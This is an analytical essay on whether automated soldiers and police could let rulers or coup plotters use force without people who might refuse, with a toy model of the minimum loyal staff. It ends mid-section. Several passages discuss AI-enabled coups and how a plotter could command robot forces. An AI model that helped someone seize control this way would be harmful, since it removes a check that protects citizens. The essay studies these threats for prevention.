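# Robot soldiers and robot police: could automated security forces entrench a central government?

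## What is the worry about robot soldiers and robot police?

Every government uses or threatens force through its security forces, meaning its army, police, paramilitary and guard units. These forces are made up of people, who can refuse orders. Political writers have long seen this as a limit on rulers, even those who recognise no other. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

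The worry about robot soldiers and robot police is that they could weaken or remove this limit. As machines take over patrolling, guarding and fighting, a government would need fewer people's agreement to use force, and in the extreme case almost nobody's. The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave the idea its modern form in *Reflections on Violence* (1969). She argued that governments have always had far better weapons than their citizens, so better weapons explain little about why some revolutions succeed. The outcome depends on whether soldiers and police still obey. When they stop, the weapons change hands, as happened in the Hungarian Revolution, in some places within hours. She added that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers.

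Arendt allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased. She also quoted a forecast that such machines would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, armies still consist mostly of people, which is a good reason to judge the argument separately from predictions of when robots will replace soldiers.

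### The argument in four premises

1. Rulers need people to use force. If a ruler's position rests mainly on money, officials or votes, robots matter less than the argument supposes. The test is how replacing people with machines would change a ruler's power.
2. Those people sometimes refuse. Defection is the general word for this, and it covers refusal of orders, deliberate inaction, desertion and a change of sides. The test is historical: how far has refusal by soldiers and police limited rulers?
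3. Machines can replace them. Here the evidence is how much of soldiers' work, and how much of police work, machines now do.
4. Machines will obey whoever controls them. This depends on how a robot force could come to obey one person, and on whether laws or designs could prevent it.

If all four premises hold, whoever controls a large enough robot force can carry out violence that human soldiers might have refused. But each premise is a matter of degree. In premise 2, much depends on how often "sometimes" is. Soldiers have often obeyed appalling orders, and if they nearly always obey, replacing them with robots removes only a very weak safeguard.

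Premise 3 does not require machines to replace everybody. A useful measure is the minimum loyal staff, the smallest number of people who must cooperate for a ruler to carry out a given use of force. Machines can greatly reduce that number without bringing it to zero. People still have to build, program and repair the machines, an objection Roger Berkowitz takes up in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He answers that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents who arrest and kill dissenters. This is psychologically plausible, though Berkowitz offers no evidence for it. It helps a ruler less if the technicians are few and hard to replace, because a handful of people who can shut down the whole force have considerable bargaining power.

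### One patrol robot, run in three ways

A remotely operated robot is controlled by a person from a distance. An autonomous system, once activated, carries out a task without further human input. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An unarmed robot that finds its own way around a building is therefore an autonomous system but not an autonomous weapon.

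The last of these definitions stays close to the American military's. That definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers weapons that an operator can override, provided they can select and engage targets without further input. A weapon can therefore count as autonomous even while a person is watching it. The core of the definition dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the later version dropped the word "human" before "operator" but otherwise kept the definition.

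Suppose a wheeled patrol robot with cameras, a loudspeaker and a gun stands in the square outside a parliament. A crowd has gathered, and the government orders the security forces to clear the square.

Under direct control, an officer in a distant room drives the robot, watches its camera feed and fires its weapon. If the officer refuses or stalls, the robot does nothing. The ruler still needs a willing person for every robot in action, although that person is now out of the crowd's reach and sees it only on a screen.

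Under supervision, the robot follows its own route, picks out people who have not left and moves to use force, while an officer watches and can stop it. One officer might watch twenty robots. An officer who freezes, looks away or goes home no longer blocks the order, because the robot goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. Deliberately doing nothing is probably the safest way for a frightened policeman to disobey, and supervision removes that option. Human control requires a person with enough information, time and authority to decide whether force is used, and an officer watching twenty robots may not have these, even with a stop button.

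A robot acting alone might be given one instruction, to keep a square empty until morning, and carry it out with nobody watching. The people who could still refuse are the commander who gives the instruction, the programmers, and the crew who charge and repair the robot, and none of them has to face the crowd.

The same robot can fit all three descriptions at different times. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the military example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed them as able to run a whole mission while an operator supervises, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each attack. The Pentagon would call a drone used this way a semi-autonomous weapon, one that engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has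 selected. A police force could likewise buy robots under a rule that an officer must approve every use of force, and a later government could change the rule without buying anything new.

Military rules are looser than many people think. Michael Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each attack. A Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. This would be a move from direct control to supervision. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. However, the doctrine concerns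 war, so it does not establish how a government would run robots among its own citizens.

The number of autonomous weapons in a country's arsenal is also a poor measure of the political danger. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. But a ruler could not use it to clear protesters from a square. A remotely operated riot robot could be much more useful for that purpose, even though it falls outside the definition.

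### Three political outcomes, and a different danger

People who discuss robot armies and tyranny often fail to distinguish three outcomes. One is a self-coup, in which a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful powers. For example, an elected president who loses the next election might declare the result void and send patrol robots to keep legislators out of their building. Human soldiers given that order would have to consider their oath and how the next leader might treat them.

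A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually by force or the threat of it. The plotter might be an officer in the chain of command or an outsider who has broken into the command system. Normally a plotter has to recruit people, and each person he approaches may report him or refuse to take part. A plotter able to command the robots could skip much of this recruiting. In a report on AI-enabled coups, the research group Forethought has examined how a plotter could gain such access.

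In the remaining outcome, an autocrat already in power becomes harder to remove, because robots have replaced the guards who might have changed sides during an uprising. The robots may not need to fire if the crowd knows that nobody can persuade them.

The distinction matters because a safeguard against one outcome can make another more likely. Robots that accept orders only from the head of government are difficult for a rebellious colonel to take over, so they lower the risk of a military coup. But they also help a president planning a self-coup or an autocrat who distrusts his generals. Spreading control among several officials hinders both of these leaders, but it may give a coup plotter more ways to gain control of the robots.

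This worry differs from the fear that machines will escape everyone's control, but the two are easily confused, as an early discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, shows. Under the post *Near-Term Risk*, some readers objected that "AI risk" properly meant danger from systems more intelligent than people. Another thought the source of a machine's power over people hardly mattered. The author replied that the post was about people gaining too much power over other people. The two fears rest on opposite assumptions about premise 4, since machines that escape control have failed to obey, whereas those in a robot-backed self-coup obey perfectly. Making machines more obedient therefore helps with loss of control but makes the danger of a self-coup worse, unless something restricts who may give the orders.

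### How the idea developed, 2012 to 2016

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published "Losing Humanity", a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army fielded them. According to a Duck of Minerva post from the same month, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had already proposed a norm against such weapons in Berlin in 2010, and the campaign group Article 36 had suggested an outright ban in April 2012. Human Rights Watch brought much more influence to the cause than either group had.

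Most of the report's case concerned war. Human Rights Watch's *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012), the release that accompanied the report, said the machines could not adequately tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. It also said that robots would lack checks that exist outside the law. They could show no compassion for their victims, and autocrats could direct them against their own people. The release brought the domestic danger to a large public, though as a supporting point. The diplomacy that followed dealt only with military use. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013 and, that November, an agreement among 117 states to hold an expert meeting under the Convention on Conventional Weapons.

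The LessWrong post *Near-Term Risk*, from mid-2013, focused on domestic politics. It began with a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez, who warned that drones able to kill without a human decision would let a few people concentrate a great deal of power. The post added that a tyrant has to persuade human soldiers, who can mutiny, whereas drones are completely obedient. That claim is too strong, because machines break down and hackers can redirect them. The post also raised the issue of cost, and suggested that a factory might produce a robot army faster than a country can raise and train a human one. It supported these arguments with reasoning but gave no actual cases.

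Its readers raised some of the best early objections. One pointed out that human soldiers also commit atrocities nobody ordered, including torture and rape, which a drone would not do out of boredom or hatred. This reader preferred to campaign for accountable drones, since a drone's orders and decisions can be logged and kept indefinitely. Another replied that such cruelty depends on seeing the victims as the enemy, which is harder when soldiers face their own countrymen. Logs help only if somebody independent of the ruler can read them, which is least likely in the countries where the danger is greatest. There was no agreement on remedies. Suarez wanted a legal ban, and one reader answered that a ban would leave massive drone armies to rogue states.

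In March 2016, Heather Roff added an explanation of why a ruler would want such machines at home, writing on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. She drew on the work of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who hold that leaders stay in power by satisfying a "winning coalition", the supporters they cannot do without. Some of these supporters must be the people who carry out repression, and they expect pay, status or favours in return. A leader would not need to reward autonomous weapons in this way. Combined with systems that track people's movements, faces and online activity, the weapons could let a leader intimidate his supporters instead of rewarding them. Roff therefore expected authoritarian governments to seek such weapons, openly or on a black market, mainly for use at home.

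Roff considered two objections. The first was that rulers need large bureaucracies, whose members want something for their support. She granted this, but replied that the past may be a poor guide because no system of oppression has yet been able to do without human enforcers. The second was that terror rarely works for long before people rise up. She replied only that they might not, depending on the regime's resources, foreign aid and technology. Both replies leave the matter open, and she described the argument as resting on several hypotheticals. The argument also leaves out that a ruler who replaces policemen with robots has to pay manufacturers and technicians, who may be foreign and may have demands of their own.

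A reader's comment on the Duck of Minerva post made the argument depend less on distant technology. Even if riot robots still needed a good deal of remote human supervision, the operators could be fewer than the police they replaced, and the regime could check their conduct through digital records. It could also keep the operators unarmed in a few buildings guarded by a small number of armed loyalists. Because robots do not fear injury, they could hold back longer and rely more on nonlethal force, which would leave a protest movement with fewer martyrs. Robots would then threaten the old limit on rulers even under direct human control.

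The same reader turned to democracies, which Roff's post had not discussed, and asked what technical and institutional mechanisms would regulate the commands given to an automated force. The reader thought cryptographic methods seemed promising, but that overseeing the programming of very powerful AI systems seemed much harder.

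## How far has refusal by soldiers and police limited rulers?

A ruler who fears an uprising needs a force strong enough to put it down, but a force that strong can also remove the ruler. Soldiers have therefore limited rulers in two ways, by refusing to act against the public and by seizing power themselves. Political scientists have studied coups much more closely than refusals, but their work on coups also helps explain why soldiers refuse, and why they so often obey.

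### The price of a loyal army

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the political scientist Milan Svolik described the ruler's dilemma in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012). In most dictatorships, the police and specialised agencies handle everyday repression but lack the people, equipment or training to suppress a crowd of several tens of thousands, so the army is the last resort. But the weapons and privileges that let soldiers crush the opposition also let them turn on the ruler. Economists call it moral hazard when someone entrusted with resources can use them for his own ends.

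Svolik argues that the outcome depends on how badly the ruler needs the army. Rulers who hardly need it, or who would rather risk an uprising than a coup, can keep it under full political control. Tunisia's presidents kept their army small, poorly equipped and out of politics, and relied on the police. In January 2011, protests overwhelmed President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's police. According to Svolik, the army chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, defied an order to help the police, and Ben Ali fled.

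A ruler who faces an extreme threat from the public has to give the army whatever it demands. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress did so because it expected a coup if it refused. When the threat from the public is moderate, the army and the government bargain. The army threatens to intervene, and the government tests whether the threat is real. Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif forced one army chief to resign in 1998, but when he tried to dismiss the next, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999, the army overthrew him.

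In the formal model in Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013), the military is most likely to intervene when the threat from the public is intermediate, and his data on interventions support this prediction. A weak threat gives the army little bargaining power, while a severe one makes the government concede without a contest. An intermediate threat leaves the most room for one side to misjudge the other.

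Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, worked out what loyalty would cost. In their model a rich elite governs, and democracy would tax it for the benefit of poorer citizens. The elite can let democracy come, build an army and pay it well enough to stay loyal, or build an army and risk a coup. Soldiers compare the wage for repression with what they could expect from taking power. The lowest wage that keeps them loyal is

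w = β[γm + (1 − γ)d]

where m is a soldier's income under military rule, d is what he would get as an ordinary worker in a democracy, and γ is the chance that a coup succeeds. A failed coup leads to democracy in this model. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, measures how much soldiers value future income compared with income now.

Suppose military rule would pay a soldier 10 and democracy 2, β is 0.9, and a coup has a 50% chance of success. The elite must then pay each soldier 5.4, nearly three times an ordinary worker's income. If that chance falls to 20%, the elite need pay only 3.24. A ruler who makes coups less likely to succeed can therefore pay soldiers less to stay loyal.

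The elite pays for an army only if the chance that repression fails is below a certain threshold. Otherwise, it allows democracy. In the basic model, the elite never underpays its army, because a peaceful transition would serve it better. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a case where the elite is exposed to coups only some of the time. The elite may then gamble on low pay, and coups against it do happen.

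An army built for repression can also threaten the democracy that follows. Soldiers know that a democratic government will shrink the army once it can, so they have little reason to trust its promises of future pay. A foreign enemy makes those promises more believable because the government will still need soldiers. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1949 and became a stable democracy, with Guatemala and El Salvador, where armies built to repress the poor eventually took power.

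However, this model omits an important kind of refusal. Its soldiers never simply decline to repress and return to barracks, because they would lose their wage and have to wait for a new regime, so they would do better to attempt a coup immediately. Real soldiers have often refused to repress without trying to govern. Their reasons can include conscience, fear of a later trial or sympathy with the crowd, but the model assumes that soldiers care only about income.

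### Why officers join the side they expect to win

Pay and privilege explain why an army might want a new ruler, but each officer must choose a side before knowing who will win. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied that choice in *Seizing Power*, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* reports that 80 per cent of sub-Saharan African countries, 67 per cent of Latin American ones and half of Asian ones had at least one attempt in that period.

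Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. A colonel who likes the government and one who prefers the plotters would both rather end up on the same side than order their troops to fire on each other. The coup succeeds if each expects the other to join it and fails if each expects the other to stay loyal, and either outcome can hold even if most officers dislike it. Officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, and that they wanted to be on the winning side and to avoid wasting their soldiers' lives.

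This explains why plotters rush to seize radio stations. According to Singh, a broadcast should declare that the army has already joined the coup, because a speech about the plotters' noble aims will persuade few officers. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains that a tenth of the army can win this way if it seizes the main buildings and silences the senior commanders, because the loyal soldiers may never learn that they are the majority.

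Singh's main statistical finding is that coups led by senior officers succeed more often than coups from lower down. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, count 238 successes in Singh's data, almost exactly half of the attempts. In their own list of 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for officers outside it. Singh argues that generals can more easily make a coup look like an accomplished fact. But generals also command more troops, and may act only when their chances are good, so the pattern alone does not establish that expectations decide coups.

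Critics have found cases that fit Singh's theory less well. In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, published in the online journal The Strategy Bridge, Beth Rabinowitz points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the broadcasts but loyal mid-level officers arrested them. The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects to Singh's claim that ideology and civilians matter little. Japanese rebels in 1936 had a reasonable chance of success until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered the army to suppress them. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public by phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Zunes (2016) complains more broadly that most research on coups ignores civil resistance.

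Orbach's examples can partly fit the coordination theory, since an emperor's order or a hostile crowd also changes what officers expect one another to do. But the examples show that these expectations depend on more than the plotters' messages. Refusal also depends on what soldiers expect of one another, because a soldier may face a court martial or worse if he refuses alone but may be safe if his whole regiment joins him. Refusal can therefore look impossible for years and then spread within days.

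### Defection and successful protest

The best-known evidence on how often refusal decides the outcome is Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of them aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their main aims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. Part of Stephan and Chenoweth's explanation was that soldiers sympathise more easily with unarmed protesters and have less reason to fear them.

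Stephan and Chenoweth recorded defection as a yes-or-no variable, and counted it only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. The most quoted result, given in cmarmitage's newsletter, *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, is that security forces defected in more than half of successful campaigns and that defection made success forty-six times more likely.

That number makes sense as a ratio of odds, which is how the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes reports its results, but it cannot be a ratio of probabilities. If 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and defections occurred in only a little over half of those successes, then about a quarter of all nonviolent campaigns succeeded without defections. Campaigns without defections therefore had at least a 25 per cent chance of success, and forty-six times that would be far more than 100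 per cent. Multiplying the odds by forty-six is possible, and would raise a 30 per cent chance of success to about 95 per cent.

That would still be an enormous effect, and there is good reason to think it overstates what defection causes. If officers join the side they expect to win, they will abandon a regime that is already failing, so the collapse at least partly causes the defections. An economic crisis or the loss of a foreign patron could also both weaken the regime and unsettle its soldiers. Counting only large-scale breakdowns makes the problem worse, because these tend to come late, and the count leaves out earlier stalling that might have changed the outcome. Separating these explanations requires knowing whether soldiers refused before or after the ruler's position became hopeless, which data with a single entry for each campaign cannot show.

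Later research has also challenged the claim that nonviolent campaigns produce more defection. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026) describe the evidence for it as "limited and mixed", which they attribute partly to measures that lump together different kinds of disloyalty. Soldiers facing an unarmed crowd and soldiers fighting rebels bear different burdens, so they may disobey in different ways. The three researchers and Tora Sagård have since published a dataset on disloyalty, described in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026).

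The comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns is disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) say that some results in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, were misreported in favour of nonviolent resistance. In an earlier version of the paper, *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?*, Holbein and Crabtree also say that modest changes to the statistical model overturn the results. Chenoweth and Stephan still say on the book's web page that nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as effective, but they posted an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables in April 2026. The figure of forty-six needs checking against those tables. Even if the critics are right about peaceful protest, defection could still matter, since rulers can lose their soldiers to violent movements too.

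### When refusal mattered and when it failed

In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government. Thousands of police, soldiers and workers' militia stood ready, though some militia members had refused to turn out. Local party officials joined a public appeal for calm, and the leadership in Berlin gave no clear order to attack. The commanders on the spot let the march pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Refusal mattered, but so did the size of the crowd, the hesitation in Berlin and the fact that Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

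Romania's army at first obeyed orders to suppress the 1989 revolution. Soldiers and police fired on protesters in Timișoara from 17 December and killed more people in Bucharest on the 21st. The next morning the defence minister, Vasile Milea, died, officially by suicide, and the army changed sides within hours. The dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled by helicopter, and a firing squad shot him on Christmas Day. The army's defection was decisive, but it came after the protests had spread to the capital and Ceaușescu had lost control of the crowd. Most of the revolution's roughly 1,100 deaths came after he fled, in confused shooting.

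South Korea gives better evidence that quiet disobedience can stop a self-coup. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag legislators out. The soldiers moved slowly and avoided using their weapons, and a commander in the capital's defence forces told reinforcements to wait outside the area. Staff and citizens blocked the doors while 190 legislators voted unanimously to end martial law, about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited the speed of that vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive conduct of soldiers and police. These soldiers acted before the president had lost, so the objection that defectors merely follow a winner is much weaker here. But they also had an elected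 parliament to defer to, and good reason to expect prosecution if they attacked it.

In 1989 the Chinese government overcame refusal within its army. Crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter Beijing in May, and many units withdrew. Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, declined to lead his men against the protesters. He lost his career and his freedom, and his army took part under other officers. The leadership also brought in troops from several distant regions, many of whom knew little about the protests. On the night of 3 June soldiers shot their way towards Tiananmen Square and killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. Xu's refusal delayed the government only briefly because so many other units were willing to obey.

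Bahrain's rulers avoided much of the risk that their forces would refuse orders. In 2011 a mostly Shia protest movement confronted a Sunni monarchy that had filled its security forces with Sunnis, including recruits from Pakistan and other countries. In Svolik's account, 1,200 troops from Saudi Arabia then saved the crumbling monarchy. Few of these men had relatives or neighbours in the crowd, and many of the foreign recruits depended on the monarchy for their jobs and their right to stay.

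### How rulers make refusal less likely

Rulers long before Bahrain's used foreign guards against their subjects, because such guards have few local ties and little future under a new government. Other rulers recruit from a loyal minority at home. Svolik's examples include Saddam Hussein, who filled his security services with men from his home town of Tikrit, and Muammar Gaddafi, who put relatives in sensitive posts in Libya. In Syria the Assad family favoured Alawis, its own minority sect. Even an Alawi officer who disliked the ruler might stay loyal because he feared what would happen to all Alawis if the regime fell. Such recruitment makes refusal rarer, but it can also give everyone else a stronger reason to rebel.

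Many rulers divide their forces so that no commander controls enough of them to take power. A presidential guard, an interior ministry force and a party militia may watch the army and each other. Researchers call this counterbalancing. In *How to Prevent Coups d'état*, Erica De Bruin found that it makes coup attempts more likely to fail, but that creating a new rival force can provoke an attempt by officers who resent it. Rival units also help a ruler survive refusal, because he can send another unit when one refuses, but they help less when every unit expects the others to refuse.

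Privileges serve the same purpose as the high wage in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Roman emperors gave cash to their guards, and Svolik suggests that the businesses run by the Egyptian and Syrian armies may be a modern equivalent. But a favoured army can protect its privileges by abandoning the ruler. Egypt's generals let Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011 and then tried to write their own budget and powers into the new constitution.

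A ruler can also try to stop protests before they grow large enough to require the army. He then faces the same dilemma with the secret police. *Preventive Repression* (2018), a formal study of such agencies, distinguishes two dangers: security agents can use their position to demand a share of power, or they can exploit it for corrupt gain. All these methods still leave a ruler dependent on other people's cooperation, and automation might reduce that dependence.

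### How strong the check has been

Refusal has occasionally limited rulers, and it has been a powerful check when a ruler needed many soldiers to use open violence against people much like themselves. It works best when soldiers expect others to refuse, when a parliament or court offers them another authority to obey, and when they could live safely under the next government. It is weakest when a ruler has loyal outsiders to use instead, when the soldiers belong to a minority that fears revenge, or when a crackdown needs only a few units. It has also done little against everyday repression, because arresting one dissident at night takes only a few willing policemen, and the rest of the force never faces an order it could refuse together.

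Soldiers' power to remove a ruler protects the public only some of the time, and what follows depends partly on how they refuse. Kara Kingma Neu (2018), studying military responses to major protest movements from 1946 to 2015, argues that democracy is more likely when an army splits than when it changes sides together. A united army can remove a ruler and then dominate the transition, as Egypt's did. Albrecht and colleagues found that coups by members of the political elite did not significantly raise the chance of democracy, while coups by outsiders roughly doubled it.

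Both kinds of pressure on rulers may also have weakened in recent decades. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports about a dozen coup attempts a year in the 1970s, compared with four or five a year in the early 2010s. The Nonviolent Action Lab, Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, says that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have failed. Movements can also fail because of poor organisation, surveillance or arrests before a large crowd forms, so that figure does not establish that soldiers have become more obedient.

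Lists of uprisings and coups probably miss some of the effect of refusal, however, because a president who expects his generals to refuse may never order a crackdown. Something close to this happened in the Philippines in 2001, when army commanders announced that they would no longer follow President Joseph Estrada's orders and he left office without a battle. Where soldiers can be expected to obey the constitution, most of the restraint may come from leaders deciding not to give such orders.

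## How would replacing people with machines change a ruler's power?

A ruler needs only enough willing people for the action he has in mind, so machines could remove his doubts about whether his forces will obey long before they replace a whole army. Automation can reduce the number of people he needs. It can also let him choose them more carefully, watch them more closely, keep them out of danger and control the streets for longer. But some of these changes give the remaining staff more power over him than an ordinary soldier had.

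### Fewer people to recruit

A largely automated police force would need far fewer people than a traditional one. Tokson (2025), an American law professor, argues in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* that a commander would have to win over fewer officers to control all the force in a city or country. In the extreme case, one person in command of an automated system could dominate an area without any human allies. Tokson applies this to local officials as well as presidents, and notes that powerful sheriffs have a long history of corruption.

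A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose each person a plotter approaches has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting him. If he approaches 4,000 people, the chance that nobody reports him is about 2%. If he approaches 280, it is about 76%. Real plotters do not tell everyone in advance, and many soldiers learn the purpose of an operation only when they arrive. But those soldiers can still refuse to take part, and a plotter with machines needs fewer of them.

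Haiti shows how small a lethal force can be. In 2025 its government created a task force that attacks criminal gangs with explosive drones, outside the normal oversight of the National Police. The prime minister reportedly leads it, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Haiti* (2026), and The Republic says its members are certain police units and private contractors. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that one contractor, Vectus Global, sent nearly 200 people under a one-year contract. Human Rights Watch counted 1,243 deaths from drone strikes between March 2025 and January 2026, including 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups, according to the statement quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026).

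Haiti's police might have been willing to fight the gangs without drones, so the drones may not have overcome any refusal. The case still matters because a head of government quickly assembled a deadly force with few people, outside the institution that would normally supervise it.

### How many people would a ruler still need?

An imaginary force of 20,000 officers makes the effect easier to follow. Let *a* be the share of the force's work that machines do, and *R* the share of the force that a particular action needs. Let *c* be the number of people the machines still require for each officer they replace. If the ruler uses machines first and people for whatever is left, the minimum loyal staff, as a share of the force, is

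max(0, *R* − *a*) + *c* × min(*a*, *R*)

The first term is the work that machines cannot cover, which officers must do, and the second is the staff who run the machines. Suppose each machine does one officer's work, one operator supervises 20 machines and one technician maintains 50. Then *c* is 1/20 + 1/50, or 0.07.

Suppressing a nationwide uprising might take the whole force, so that *R* = 1. Without machines, the ruler needs all 20,000 officers. If machines do half the work, he needs 10,000 officers and 700 operators and technicians, or 10,700 people. If they do 90% of it, he needs 3,260 people. If they do all of it, he needs 1,000 operators and 400 technicians, or 1,400 people.

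If 30% of the officers, or 6,000 people, would obey any order and the ruler knows who they are, he can act once machines do about 75% of the work. At 74%, he needs 6,236 people and is 236 short. Replacing just 400 more officers brings the machines' share to 76%, where he needs 5,864 people and has 136 to spare.

Gradual replacement can therefore have a sudden political effect. Each percentage point of automation reduces the number of loyal staff the ruler needs by 186, but for years he still has too few to carry out the crackdown. Then one more routine purchase makes it possible. Nobody outside the force would notice the change, and the ruler might not know exactly when it happened.

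In practice, the threshold could be unclear, since neither the ruler nor the officers know how many would obey. The ruler could also reach it early, because officers watch one another when deciding whether to refuse, and an officer who thinks the machines can manage without him has less reason to risk his career or his life. The share who obey may then rise as automation advances, without anyone becoming more loyal.

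The 30% figure is invented, but it can be compared with real survey results. In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty American troops. Only 9% said they would "obey any order", according to Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty*. If only 9% of the imaginary force obeyed, the ruler would have to wait until machines did 98% of the work. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% of the troops understood their duty to uphold the constitution and humanitarian law even against orders. If all the other 20% obeyed, including those who did not know or would not comment, the threshold would be 86%. Soldiers may well be more obedient under orders than in a survey, so 9% is probably too low for a real crackdown.

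Smaller actions need much less automation. Sealing off a parliament and arresting the opposition's leaders might take a fifth of the force, or 4,000 officers. A ruler with 6,000 unconditional loyalists could do this without machines. One with only 1,800, the 9% in the survey, would need machines to do about 12% of the force's work. If machines did 20%, he would need just 200 operators and 80 technicians, provided that the other 16,000 officers did not intervene.

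That is a big condition, because 16,000 armed people could easily stop 280. But they would have to act against the government, and each would want to know that the others would join in. The ruler could therefore do without their obedience as long as they hesitated. In Seoul in December 2024, soldiers who moved slowly gave legislators time to vote down martial law. If machines had been sealing the building, the soldiers' slowness would have helped President Yoon instead.

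### How much depends on the support staff

The results are very sensitive to *c*. The table uses the same force of 20,000 and an action that needs all of it. The last two columns give the share of work that machines must do before the ruler has enough people.

| People per officer replaced (*c*) | Staff needed at 50% automation | At 90% | At 100% | Threshold if 30% would obey | Threshold if 9% would obey |
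|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10,200 | 2,360 | 400 | 71% | 93% |
| 0.07 | 10,700 | 3,260 | 1,400 | 75% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 12,000 | 5,600 | 4,000 | 88% | never |
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 | never | never |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | never | never |

If *c* is 0.5, the 6,000 loyalists are not enough even when machines do everything. If *c* is 1, automation does not reduce the number of people needed. A government whose robots each need their own driver is roughly in this position, and some military drones have needed far larger crews. The argument that automation lets a ruler rely on fewer people therefore depends on one person overseeing many machines.

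The number of loyal people a ruler needs also depends on how long the operation lasts. A technician who refuses to work tonight may not affect the robots until next week, so for a single night a ruler may need only the operators. To control a country by force for a year, he also needs spare parts, software updates, a working communications network and the people who provide them. A self-coup may therefore need a much smaller loyal staff than the long repression that follows it.

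No government has to plan any of this. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect states to automate because their rivals are doing so, machines can be cheaper than officials, and automation could give states more predictable control. A government with no intention of repressing anyone could pass the threshold while trying to save money or keep up with a foreign army, and its successor would inherit the automated forces.

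Going back to human police could also be difficult. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, warns that officers will lose some of their core skills as machines take over their work. A later government that wanted human police again would have to retrain them. But the loss of skill would probably hurt a ruler too, since he could not easily fall back on people if the machines failed.

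### Choosing, watching and paying those who remain

A ruler who needs 20,000 people has to accept nearly everyone his police force can recruit, but one who needs 1,400 can be selective and could take them all from his home region or from a minority that fears revenge if he falls. Kulveit and colleagues argue that security forces keep a government tied to its people partly because it cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from. If it does, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. A small force can come from a small part of the population, and the ruler can then treat everyone else much worse.

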